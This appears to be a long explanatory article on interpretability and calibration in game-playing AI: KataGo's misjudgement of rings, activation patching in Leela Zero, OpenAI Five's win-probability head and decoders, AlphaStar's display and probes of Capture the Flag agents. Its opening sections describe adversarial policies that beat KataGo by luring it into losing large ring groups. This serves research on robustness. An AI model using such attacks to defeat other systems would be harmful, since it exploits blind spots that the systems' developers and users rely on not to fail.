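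Against an opponent that steered every game towards a ring, KataGo won only 27 of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits without the rule against early passes. If we took one position rated 99% from each of those games, KataGo's observed win rate from those positions would be 2.7%. The network would be the same as before, so the difference would come from the choice of positions. Calibration is measured on a particular set of positions, so good calibration on self-play games is weak evidence of good calibration in games that an opponent has steered elsewhere.

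Two published measurements come close to a calibration test. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) describes a network that forecasts the win rate for many values of komi. The komi at which the forecast crosses 50% is used as the predicted margin, and the study compares it with the real result. In one example, the network predicted that Black would finish 5 points ahead on the board, and Black finished 3 ahead. This comparison tests the accuracy of the predicted margins, but not the calibration of the win rates.

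Wang and colleagues measured the loss −ln(p), where p is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. A 99% forecast of a KataGo win gives a loss of 0.01 if KataGo wins and 4.6 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes dominate the average. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's loss stayed well above its level in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. This shows directly that its forecasts were worse outside ordinary games. Measuring how often KataGo won at each predicted probability would require a calibration curve, which this loss doesn't provide.

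### Three attempts at a repair

Since December 2022, KataGo's official training has started some self-play games from hand-picked positions with rings. These games made up 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new version with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against this version. After that training, the adversary won 47% of games even when KataGo had 4,096 visits.

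Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the attack on later versions of KataGo. A new adversary won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits, again by capturing a ring. Another, trained against the December 2023 version, used an attack that needs no ring. KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and the rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing. This attack worked in 91% of games at 512 visits, but less often with more search.

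Next, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary, which used less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program, won 81% at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training had given some protection. The new rings looked almost the same to a person as the old ones and were about as easy to defend.

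The third repair changed the network's design. KataGo uses convolutions, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, so it takes many layers to combine information about distant stones. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutions with a vision transformer, in which every point can use information from every other point in a single layer. They trained it by self-play until it reached the level of top human players. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had not been trained against this network, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

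Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions are not the cause and that self-play is a likely remaining candidate, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to judge rings correctly. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicate both parts of that conclusion. They trained two networks on a million games by strong human players, one using only convolutions and the other mixing in transformer layers. The mixed network cut the mean squared error in recognising rings from 2.58 to 1.07. On 24 of the adversary's games, it lowered what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%.

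So the design does seem to matter somewhat. However, the 24 games were a fixed set, and Tseng and colleagues had found that it is fairly easy to defend against a fixed attack but that new adversaries still succeed. The convolutional network learned from human games and also did poorly, which suggests that self-play is not the whole explanation. Rings are rare in both human games and self-play, which may be the simplest reason that neither teaches a network to judge them.

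### Looking for the cause inside KataGo

Wang and colleagues also studied the network's internals, using pairs of boards that differed by one or two stones, with the ring complete on one board and broken on the other. In one pair from a real game, changing the colour of one stone broke the ring but left the best moves, the liberties and the fate of every group unchanged, and moved the score by at most a point. Many KataGo checkpoints still evaluated the two boards very differently. This is good evidence that the misjudgement depends on the ring itself.

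They then compared the activations. Each layer of this version of KataGo produces 256 grids of activations, called channels, with one number per point of the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed between the boards across the whole grid, and there were no comparable differences in earlier layers. The same channels stood out when they compared the original network with one trained on ring positions. When a pair of boards differed by one stone but the ring was broken on both, there was no unusual difference in these channels.

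All of this evidence is correlational. The researchers did not alter the channels to test whether the win estimate changed, and they note that the cause may lie earlier in the network. Differences between the original and retrained networks were already large around layer 21.

Wang and colleagues report Wu's hypothesis that information about a group spreads from stone to stone through the network's layers. In a ring, this information can travel all the way round and return to where it began, and the network cannot detect that it has already counted it. The network would then count each liberty several times and rate the ring as very safe. However, KataGo's input already marks every stone whose group has one, two or three liberties. The network would therefore rate a group close to capture as safe only if it were overrating something other than the group's last few liberties.

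### How Leela Zero reads a ladder

Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) went a step further by studying a simpler judgement, about ladders, in Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture on every move and the defender can only extend by one stone, so the chase zigzags across the board. It normally ends at the edge, where the attacker captures the chased stones. But if another of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, already lies in the path, the defender escapes. KataGo would have been a poor subject because its input already includes the answer to simple ladders.

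Du made 50 pairs of boards, identical except that one had a breaker. Without a breaker, Leela Zero's policy gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7%, and with one it gave 3.4%. To find where the difference arises, Du used activation patching, copying activations from the board with a breaker into a run on the board without one. The effect of a patch is

(log p_patched − log p_without) / (log p_with − log p_without)

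where "with" and "without" refer to the breaker. An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 100% means that it reproduced the whole difference.

Leela Zero has 40 layers of 256 channels each. Patching only channel 118 in the first five layers, which involves 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 numbers, had an effect of 79.9%. That would lower a typical probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Information can travel at most two points per layer in each direction, so on the study's example board the breaker could not affect the ladder move before the fourth layer. By then channel 118 already differed sharply between the two boards.

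Because this is an intervention, it supports the causal claim that, on these boards, channel 118 carries most of the information that makes the policy reject a bad ladder. The boards were artificial, though, and their ladders ran in only one of the four possible directions. The network has separate mechanisms for these directions. Du traced 154 contributing pieces in the earlier layers, but together they reproduced only 31.5% of the ladder judgement, so how the channel gets its information is still largely unexplained. The study also tested the policy without search, so the result may not apply to the win estimate or to the move the full program would play.

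Du's examination of the weights also shows why activations drawn over a board can mislead. The value head takes positive and negative evidence from two offset checkerboard patterns, so a bright point doesn't necessarily mean that anything important is happening there. Information about passing is stored mostly along the top edge, with a smaller amount in the third row from the bottom. Du used this to predict that one of four rotated copies of a board would get a higher probability of passing, and the probability was two to three times higher for that copy than for the others. KataGo's ownership map is safer to read point by point, because training compares each number with the real owner of that point.

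Existing methods are enough to try the same thing on KataGo's rings. One could run the network on a board with a doomed ring and copy in the layer-26 channels from the matching board with the ring broken. If the win estimate fell, those channels would carry at least part of the misjudgement. In a comment under *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, the poster polytope, whom Tseng and colleagues identify as KataGo's developer, recommended looking for miscounted eyes before miscounted liberties. Two eyes make a group safe almost regardless of its surroundings, while the value of extra liberties depends on the stones nearby. A network that counted one partial eye several times around a ring would therefore strongly predict that the ring was alive, even if it counted the liberties correctly.

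## OpenAI Five: a win probability added for inspection

OpenAI Five is a program that plays the team video game *Dota 2*. In April 2019 it won both games of a match against OG, the reigning world champions. It also produced a running estimate of its chance of winning, which the developers showed to audiences and studied after the games. Unlike AlphaGo and KataGo, OpenAI Five plays without search (OpenAI, 2018). Its policy picks actions directly, so the win estimate doesn't affect them once a game has begun.

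In *Dota 2*, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and collects gold and experience to make it stronger. Towers guard the way to each base, and a team wins by destroying the main building inside the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

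*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes the network. Every 0.133 seconds, it takes in about 16,000 numbers, such as the position and health of each visible unit. These feed an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent layer whose hidden state carries information from one step to the next. A separate copy of the network, with its own hidden state, controls each of the five heroes.

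### Why the value estimate was not enough

The hidden state feeds both the policy and a value head, which serves as a critic during training. The value estimate can't be converted to a chance of winning, because the program earns rewards for many things besides winning. The basic reward is 5 for a win and between 2.25 and 4.5 for a tower, and a hero's death subtracts 1. Gold, experience and health bring smaller rewards.

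Distant rewards also count for less. In the final version of OpenAI Five, the discount multiplied a reward t seconds away by about e^(−t/840). A guaranteed win 20 minutes away would add only 5 × 0.24 = 1.2 to the value estimate. A team about to collect a lot of gold could have a high value estimate but no more than a 50% chance of winning.

In late June 2018 the developers added a separate output for the probability of winning. According to OpenAI (2018), its purpose was to "introspect" what the program was predicting. The network diagram that OpenAI (2018) published that August shows it as a small, separate output next to the ones that select the action and its target.

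### Labels for unfinished games

The new head needed a label for every training position, ideally 1 if the team went on to win and 0 if it lost. But OpenAI trained the network on short segments of games. The machines running self-play sent their data every 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play, because waiting up to two hours for a game to end would have left the data badly out of date. A 45-minute game produces about 80 segments, and only the last one contains the result.

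For every other segment, the label is the head's own prediction at the end of that segment. Take the last three segments of a game that the team won, and suppose that training moves each prediction a tenth of the way to its label:

| Segment | Prediction at the start | Prediction at the end | Label for the whole segment | New prediction at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
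| B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.80 | game won | 1 | 0.82 |

The end of segment A is also the start of segment B. Training on B raises the prediction at that moment from 0.60 to 0.62, so in the next similar game, the label for A will be 0.62. This is temporal-difference learning with half-minute steps. The label has no discount, so a forecast at minute 5 can converge to the full chance of winning.

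Berner and colleagues write that this method trains such heads "to a degree of calibration and accuracy", but they give no calibration curve. The results come from self-play, 80% of it against the current network and 20% against older versions, so any calibration may not hold in games against people.

### A head that hardly affects the agent

In KataGo, errors in the ownership map lead to corrections throughout the network, which speed up its learning. For most of OpenAI Five's auxiliary heads, the developers stopped such corrections at the LSTM, so only the head's own weights changed. The win-probability head's corrections did reach the LSTM and the rest of the agent, but with a very small weight, which Berner and colleagues attributed to "historical reasons".

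The head is therefore close to a probe trained alongside the agent. Because it slightly influenced the LSTM, we can't be sure that all the information it uses would have been in the hidden state anyway. Most of it probably would have been, because the critic shares the LSTM and influenced it much more strongly, and predicting future rewards takes much of the same information as predicting the winner.

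Berner and colleagues, in an appendix on computing costs, list the win-probability head among the outputs "not necessary for gameplay or training". The network itself does not need these outputs, but two auxiliary heads did affect games. One forecasts how each hero's wealth will rank within the team at the end of the game, and a hand-written script uses this forecast to decide which heroes buy the items the team shares. The other is the win-probability head, which the developers used to choose heroes.

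### Choosing heroes by win probability

Before a normal game, the two teams take turns picking heroes in a stage called the draft. OpenAI had trained the program on random line-ups, so it had no policy for drafting. But little except the line-ups varies on the first frame of a game, so the win probability on that frame effectively rates one line-up against the other. The developers made an artificial first frame for each of the 11 million possible match-ups and recorded the predicted win probability. They then wrote a tree search to find the best draft. During the draft, the win estimate determines the choice, as it does in TD-Gammon.

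The ratings apply to games in which the network plays both line-ups. Berner and colleagues found that the 2019 version rated the hero Earthshaker lower than human players usually do. They thought this was because the network had trouble with the geometry of one of Earthshaker's abilities, which made the hero do worse in training games. A human team that picked Earthshaker would not have this trouble, so the win estimate would be too high for OpenAI Five.

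In the draft for the first game against OG, the search assumed that both sides would pick as well as possible, so OpenAI Five's estimated win probability changed only when the human team made a pick that the network rated as a mistake. The human team's first pick raised the estimate from 52.8% to 65.1%, and the next two raised it further. It stayed constant over the last two, one of which was Riki, a hero that people play very differently from OpenAI Five. These estimates don't show whether the early picks were mistakes for human players.

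The estimate after a draft is also suspect because a search through millions of match-ups tends to find the ones the network overrates. Suppose a hundred available line-ups all have a true 70% chance of winning, and the network's estimates are off by up to ten points in either direction. The search will pick a line-up rated close to 80%. The head could be perfectly calibrated on the random line-ups of its training games and still be overconfident about the line-ups it helped to choose.

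### Three forecasts in August 2018

OpenAI showed both the drafting program and the win estimates at a public match on 5 August 2018. The opponents were five strong players, four of whom had played professionally. OpenAI reported the estimates at the end of each draft:

| Game | Who picked OpenAI Five's heroes | Win estimate after the draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The drafting program | 95% | Won in 21 minutes 37 seconds |
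| 2 | The drafting program | 76.2% | Won in 24 minutes 53 seconds |
| 3 | The audience, trying to pick badly | 2.9% | Lost in 35 minutes 47 seconds |

The first forecast surprised the human observers, who thought that the match-up was about even. If the three forecasts were exactly right and the games independent, the probability of all three results would be

0.95 × 0.762 × (1 − 0.029) ≈ 0.70

A forecaster who gives every game 50% would assign the three results a probability of 0.5³ = 0.125. OpenAI Five's forecasts assigned them 5.6 times that probability, which is decent evidence that the head could distinguish a good draft from a terrible one.

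But the results provide very little evidence about calibration. A more cautious forecaster who gave 75%, 60% and 20% would have assigned them a probability of 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.36, so the three games favour OpenAI Five's forecasts over the cautious ones by less than 2 to 1. A reckless forecaster who gave 99%, 99% and 1% would get 0.97 and beat both. When the favourite wins every time, more extreme forecasts always score better, so these games cannot reveal overconfidence. Testing the 95% figure requires enough games with that forecast to include some losses, and if the forecast is calibrated, only about one game in twenty will be a loss.

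The first two wins are also weak evidence that OpenAI Five's heroes gave it an advantage. It may simply have been the better team, in which case it would have won most games from an even draft too. Game 3 is more informative about the draft, because the same program lost to the same players when it had bad heroes.

During game 3 the win estimate climbed from 2.9% to 17% before the team lost. This is compatible with good calibration, so it isn't necessarily an error. If the team wins 29 of 1,000 games that start at 2.9%, and wins 17% of the games that ever reach an estimate of 17%, then at most 29 / 0.17 ≈ 170 games can get that high. Such a climb could therefore happen in up to about one game in six, and the team would still lose most of those games.

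### When the head stopped working

Later that month, OpenAI Five lost two games to professional players at The International, the main *Dota 2* tournament. There are no usable win estimates from either game. In a forum thread, the writer gwern quotes OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman as explaining that the head "had a regression", probably because the team had stopped training it in order to put more computation into gameplay.

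This is expected for a head that the policy does not need. The rest of the network kept learning, so the same activations gradually came to represent different things, while the head's weights still fitted the older version. The head's output could become useless without harming play, even while the hidden state still contained good information about who was ahead. A bad win estimate from such a head is therefore weak evidence that the agent's assessment of the game is wrong.

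OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) nevertheless describes the program as keeping "a good chance of winning" for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Given Brockman's remark, that is best taken as the developers' judgement rather than a measurement from the head. Observers also thought both games were close early on.

### Game 1 against OG

By April 2019 the head was working again. Gwern's notes on the OG match put the estimates after the drafts at about 70% for the first game and 60% for the second. The program also occasionally posted its estimated chance of winning in the game's chat, where its opponents could read it. The Game Haus (2019) called this trash talk. Although the estimates played no part in the program's decisions, they could have influenced the people who saw them.

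Berner and colleagues plotted the win estimate throughout the first game and marked two events. At about 5 minutes, the human team killed three of OpenAI Five's heroes in quick succession, and the estimate dropped. At about 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three human heroes in a row and gathered its team in the middle of the map to advance. The estimate reached 95%, and OpenAI Five went on to win.

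Unlike AlphaGo's value network in game 4 against Lee Sedol, this estimate changed when the important events happened. But these events were easy to notice. The network's input includes whether each hero is alive and how often it has died, and any spectator would have changed their mind at the same moments. A harder test would compare the head with a simple formula that uses only the lead in gold and kills. Berner and colleagues report no such comparison, though they remark that even inexperienced spectators can use rough rules to judge who is ahead.

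OpenAI compared the curve with those of another agent, Rerun. It trained Rerun from scratch after the OG match, using the same design and the final version of the game. Training took about two months, and Rerun eventually won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The researchers fed the recording of the OG game to a series of Rerun checkpoints and plotted the win estimate of each.

Version 5,000, from early in training, could already recognise some situations that favour a win. Early checkpoints were less confident than later ones, and by version 56,000 the curve was close to the one OpenAI Five produced during the match. The two agents learned from separate sets of self-play games, so the shape of the curve cannot be an accident of one training run.

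One game can't support Berner and colleagues' description of this as predictions that keep getting better. OpenAI Five won, so a forecast of 100% from the first second would have scored best. Moving closer to OpenAI Five's curve is an improvement only if that curve was right. The two agents also shared a design, reward function and training method, so they could easily share mistakes. New adversaries could still beat later versions of KataGo, for example, by capturing rings. To show that the forecasts improved, the researchers would have to score every checkpoint on the results of many games, including games that OpenAI Five lost.

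### Decoding a hero's next target

The same developers also tried to read more specific forecasts from the hidden state. At the August 2018 match they showed an output that predicted where a hero would be six seconds later. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, extended this to events much further ahead. They trained small multilayer networks, which they call hidden-state decoders, to make predictions from the LSTM's hidden state. Some predict whether a hero will soon reach a region of the map or help destroy a particular enemy tower. Others predict kills, deaths, future gold, or the loss of the team's own buildings.

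For an event such as the fall of a tower, the label at step t is

yₜ = max(γ yₜ₊₁, xₜ), with γ = 1 − 1/900

where xₜ is 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 at the event and shrinks slightly with each step back in time. As 900 steps take two minutes, it is about 0.78 thirty seconds before the event, 0.61 a minute before and 0.47 ninety seconds before. If a training segment ends before anything happens, the decoder's own forecast at that point takes the place of the missing future, as in the win-probability head.

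The output mixes how likely an event is with how soon it will come. A value of 0.47 can mean that an attack is certain in ninety seconds, or that there is a 60% chance of an attack in thirty seconds (0.6 × 0.78 ≈ 0.47). For this reason, Berner and colleagues warn against reading the tower forecasts as calibrated probabilities. The win probability has no discount, so it doesn't have this problem.

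Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. They turned each output into a yes or no with a threshold that they had chosen on 4,000 other games, and measured two scores. Recall is the share of real events that the decoder flags. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that turn out to be right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 towers fall and a decoder flags 80 of them along with 40 false alarms, its recall is 0.80, its precision is 80/120 ≈ 0.67 and its F1 is about 0.73.

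Forecasts of the team's own attacks on buildings reached their best scores around version 10,000, while forecasts of the enemy's attacks were still improving when training ended at version 56,000. The decoders also predicted events further in advance when applied to the hidden states of later checkpoints.

To illustrate the decoder's predictions in the two games against OG, Raiman and colleagues drew a red line on the map from each hero to any building the decoder predicted it would attack within a minute. In the first game, the lines ran to towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy those towers. By then new lines ran to towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds later. In the second game, the lines ran to a tower at the top of the map and then to one at the edge of the enemy base. When an enemy hero came to defend the second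 tower, the lines to it disappeared.

Raiman and colleagues claim these results are evidence that OpenAI Five plans its objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. That claim about what happens inside the agent needs more support. Even if it is wrong, the lines would be useful to humans playing on the same team as the program, as some did at the OG event, because a teammate mostly needs to know where the others are going.

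### Does a forecast reveal a plan?

If all five heroes are walking up the middle of the map towards a damaged tower and no enemy is near, a spectator could forecast that the tower will fall within a minute. A decoder could make the same forecast from the hidden state, which contains information about the heroes' positions and the tower's damage. The forecast would be right even if each hero only ever chose the step that looked best at that moment and the network stored nothing about the tower as a goal. Berner and colleagues raise this possibility when they introduce the auxiliary heads, asking whether the agent plans to attack a tower or just deals as much damage as it can in the next few seconds.

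The decoders' results show that they can use the hidden state to predict events OpenAI Five does not intend, such as the destruction of its own buildings. If the hidden state supports forecasts of the enemy's attacks, forecasts of the team's own attacks may work in the same way.

Progress over training does not fully fit the planning claim either. Forecasts of the team's own attacks stopped improving around version 10,000, while Rerun kept getting much stronger. If these scores measured planning, it would have stopped developing early. But planning may have kept improving while stronger opponents disrupted more attacks, making them harder to forecast. The scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

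The figure of 30 to 90 seconds also depends partly on the decoders' settings. A decoder that fits its labels perfectly outputs about 0.47 for an event that is certain to happen in 90 seconds. With a threshold of 0.5, it could not flag the event until about 83 seconds beforehand, however early the agent had settled on it. A lower threshold or a slower discount would allow earlier flags but would also cause more false alarms.

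Raiman and colleagues see reason to expect plans in the LSTM because its memory is one of the few things that could keep a hero's actions consistent for a minute or more. But the state of the game can also keep them consistent. Once the policy has moved a hero halfway to a tower, the hero's new position is part of the next input, and the policy will probably move it forward again. Training also gave the LSTM little direct incentive to store a goal for that long, because the corrections to its weights reached back only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds. It could still have learned to keep information for longer, since a method of preserving information over 16 steps may continue to work beyond them.

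The decoder may also be computing the prediction itself. If the hidden state contains a hero's position and speed, a decoder with several layers can combine them into the hero's position six seconds later, even if the agent never does. And even when a network has calculated something, it may not act on it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) tested language models on artificial grammars, path-finding tasks and ordinary text, and found that their hidden states keep information about correct continuations that the models do not go on to produce. Those alternatives may have played some part in the choice, but someone who decoded one of them and called it the plan would have predicted the wrong output.

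Several controls could narrow down what the decoders found in OpenAI Five. The simplest is the standard comparison with a decoder trained on the raw input. That decoder would need the recent history of inputs too, because the hidden state also stores information about things no longer visible. Another control is a linear probe on the hidden state, which would be much less able to compute the answer itself. Raiman and colleagues note that earlier studies used linear classifiers, but report no results from one on OpenAI Five.

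The comparison they do report, between checkpoints, shows that training changed what the decoders could forecast, but this could have happened in several ways. A trained LSTM may keep a better record of the game. Better agents may also play more orderly games, which would raise the decoders' scores even if the hidden state had not become more informative. Testing every checkpoint on one fixed set of games would rule out this second explanation.

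To look for a plan, one could search the recorded games for pairs of moments where the visible situation is nearly the same but the team goes on to attack different towers. A decoder that still picked the right tower would have to be using information the hidden state had carried over from earlier, since the current inputs would barely differ. That would be much better evidence for a stored intention, though the information could also be a memory of where the enemy was last seen.

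Only an intervention could show that the agent uses such information. A researcher could change the hidden state so that the decoder's forecast switches from the top tower to the middle one, leave the game as it is, and count how often the heroes change direction. If the heroes carry on as before, the information the decoder picks up doesn't affect where they go. Raiman and colleagues report no such experiment, though other researchers later ran similar tests on chess and Sokoban networks.

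## AlphaStar and Capture the Flag: activations on screen and neurons matched to game events

In January 2019 DeepMind showed a network's activations directly, in a visualisation of AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, turned OpenAI Five's hidden state into forecasts before drawing them on the map. AlphaStar had beaten Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest players, 5–0 the month before. Viewers of the visualisation have to guess what the activations stand for. DeepMind researchers had already studied that question in 2018 by measuring which activations went with which game events in agents that play Capture the Flag.

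In *StarCraft II*, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Players can see enemy units only when their own units are nearby, so they send out scouts to learn what the opponent is building.

### The panels from game 2

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) includes a visualisation of game 2 of the match. The caption lists the raw observation that goes into the network, its internal activations, some of the actions under consideration, the predicted outcome and MaNa's view of the game.

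The raw observation panel can help rule out explanations for AlphaStar's behavior. This version of AlphaStar read the details of every visible unit directly from the game, without moving a camera, so the panel covers more than a human player could have on screen at once. If AlphaStar retreats from an army that is missing from the panel, it cannot be seeing that army at that moment, but it could be reacting to an earlier sighting, because its LSTM carries information forward.

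MaNa's view is shown for the audience, and AlphaStar had no access to it. Comparing it with the raw observation shows what was hidden from AlphaStar. It can also lead viewers to misjudge AlphaStar's moves. Someone who has watched MaNa prepare an attack may think AlphaStar's lack of defences is a blunder, even though AlphaStar had no information about the attack.

The actions under consideration include where to click and what to build. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how a later version of AlphaStar chooses the type of action first, then the units that will carry it out, then the target. Each choice depends on the ones before, so a map of click locations can mislead. For example, the policy might give "attack" a probability of 90% and "build" 10%. If it builds, it will use one particular spot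 80% of the time, and if it attacks, its most likely target has a probability of 20%. A map of these conditional probabilities would show the building spot four times as bright as the target, but the overall probabilities are 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% for the building spot and 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% for the target. DeepMind doesn't explain which kind of probability the panel shows, or whether it shows probabilities at all.

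The word "considered" also overstates what AlphaStar does. Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaStar has no tree search, so it doesn't simulate what would happen after each option. The options shown are most likely just the ones to which the policy gave a noticeable probability. This panel is still the closest to AlphaStar's behaviour, because the program takes its actions from the policy.

The activations are much harder to read. A transformer processes the list of game units, relating each one to the others, and its output goes into an LSTM with three layers of 384 neurons. Unlike the numbers in KataGo's ownership map, these neurons have no assigned place or meaning. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with all their connections, would change the picture of the activations but not how AlphaStar plays.

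A patch of the display might light up whenever a battle starts. It could be responding to the battle, the number of enemy units in view or the rate at which AlphaStar is issuing commands, and a viewer could probably not tell which from one game.

### Where the predicted outcome could come from

DeepMind's January post lists a "centralised value baseline" among the network's parts but doesn't define it. In research on multiplayer games, a centralised critic usually receives information from more than one player. Vinyals and colleagues describe a value function of this kind in the later version of AlphaStar. During training, this function takes in the opponent's observations as well as AlphaStar's own.

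The purpose is to separate good decisions from luck. Suppose that, given everything AlphaStar has observed, there is an even chance that MaNa has a large hidden army. AlphaStar wins 90% of the games in which he doesn't and 10% of those in which he does. Wins count as +1 and losses as −1, so a critic limited to AlphaStar's observations can only estimate a 50% chance of winning, or v = 0. Every result differs from this estimate by 1, and training reinforces or discourages AlphaStar's actions based on a result that mostly depended on the hidden army. A critic with both players' observations gives v = +0.8 or v = −0.8, which reduces the average squared difference from the result from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

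Giving the value function the opponent's observations during training doesn't let AlphaStar cheat, because the policy never receives them. Vinyals and colleagues measured how much they help by training agents against a fixed set of opponents on one map, with both sides playing the same race. The agents won 82% of their games on average when the value function had the opponent's observations and 22% when it didn't. Given that difference, the hidden information must have changed the value estimates a good deal.

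Once training is over, AlphaStar doesn't need a value function to play. Only 55 million of the later version's 139 million weights are necessary for choosing actions. Someone therefore had to run the value function specially for the display, or use some other output. The predicted outcome could have come from:

- the value function with both players' observations, which DeepMind could have supplied, since it had MaNa's view for the visualisation;
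- a value function with only AlphaStar's observations;
- a separate head trained to predict the winner, like the one in OpenAI Five.

Neither the January post nor the Nature paper identifies the inputs used for the displayed prediction. Vinyals and colleagues also note that MaNa played against a different, preliminary version of AlphaStar, so their description of the value function may not apply to it.

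If the prediction used both players' observations, it isn't AlphaStar's own judgement. In the example above, the display would show 10% whenever MaNa had the hidden army, even though AlphaStar's observations supported 50%. A viewer might conclude that AlphaStar knew it was losing and attacked anyway, but the attack could have been sensible given what it had observed. Checking calibration can't show which observations the prediction used, because both forecasts could be perfectly calibrated.

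Public material could help show whether the win prediction used MaNa's observations as well as AlphaStar's. DeepMind released the replays of all the games, so one could look for moments when MaNa began something important out of AlphaStar's sight. If the prediction fell at once, before AlphaStar could have found out, it almost certainly used MaNa's observations. If it fell only when an AlphaStar scout arrived, it probably used AlphaStar's alone.

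The meaning of the number is also slightly uncertain. In the later version, one value function predicts the game's result, scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount, so its output can be converted to a win probability if draws are rare. Bonuses for following a human strategy have separate value functions. The January post, however, describes agents with individual learning objectives, such as winning while building more of a particular unit. If an agent received 1 for an ordinary win and 2 for a win with that unit, and one value function predicted the total, a high value could mean either a likely win or a likely bonus.

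### Two hundred facts about Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, two teams each have a base with a flag. A player scores by taking the enemy flag and carrying it home while their own team's flag is safe there. Players can tag opponents, who return to their own base after a delay. A tagged flag carrier drops the flag, which is then "stray" until someone touches it.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play capture the flag in a modified version of *Quake III Arena*. They published the work in *Science* in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*. The agents, called FTW (For The Win), played in teams of two on randomly generated maps and won more often than strong human players. Each agent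 received only a small first-person image and a reward signal. Two LSTMs held its hidden state, one updated at every step and the other every few steps.

An FTW agent's value head predicts rewards for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, rather than who will win. Each agent's reward for each event changed over training. The discount is 0.99 per step at 15 steps a second, so a reward ten seconds away counts for 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 22% of its full amount, and one thirty seconds away for about 1%. A game lasts five minutes, so the value estimate can be high while the team is losing, as with OpenAI Five.

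To find out what the hidden state contained, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" They asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which made 200 questions in all. The game engine supplied the correct answers. They fitted a linear probe for each of the 200, using 4.5 million game situations. Because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, they tested the probes on whole games left out of the fitting.

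They scored each probe by the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher output to a random moment when the fact is true than to one when it is false. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect probe scores 100%. The probe for "both flags are stray" scored 91% on an FTW agent and 70% on a baseline agent trained by ordinary self-play with hand-set rewards.

A probe can score 91% without being right 91% of the time. For example, it could catch 80% of the moments when both flags are stray and raise a false alarm at 15% of the others. If both flags are stray 1% of the time, then over 10,000 moments the probe would raise 80 correct alarms and 1,485 false ones. The information is clearly present in the activations, but if someone used this probe as a live display, about 95% of its alarms would be false.

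The comparison with the baseline also has several possible explanations. The FTW agent had two LSTMs and an external memory, while the baseline had one LSTM, so the probe on the FTW agent may have had more information to use. The two agents also differed in their rewards and in how they trained. Jaderberg and colleagues probed an untrained FTW agent too, which is a better control for what learning added. They found that as training progressed, the probes first became good at detecting facts about the agent's own base, then facts about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later facts about tagging and the teammate.

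The questions about the future cover only the next 20 frames, which last at most 1.3 seconds at 15 observations a second. A probe that predicts the agent will soon be in the enemy base may only be detecting that the agent is already at the entrance. These results therefore provide even less evidence of planning than OpenAI Five's decoders did.

### Neurons for a stolen flag and a teammate's flag

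Researchers could read some facts from a single neuron. Jaderberg and colleagues recorded an agent over 100 games against scripted opponents. For each fact, they searched for the single neuron and threshold that best separated moments when the fact was true from those when it was false. If this rule was right more than 97% of the time, they called the neuron distinctly selective. The FTW agent had four such neurons and the baseline had two. In a later post, *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) give as examples a neuron that activates when the opponents have taken the agent's flag and another that activates when its teammate is holding a flag.

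The 2018 paper describes the teammate neuron as active "if and only if" the teammate has the flag, which is a little stronger than the test supports. Each game has 4,500 steps, so a rule that is right 97% of the time can be wrong for 135 steps, or nine seconds of a five-minute game. For rare events, 97% is too easy a standard, because always predicting "no" is right 98% of the time if the event happens only 2% of the time. This probably isn't a serious problem for the flag neurons, because flags change hands often, and the researchers also plotted the neurons' activations separately for each situation, which is better evidence than the accuracy figure.

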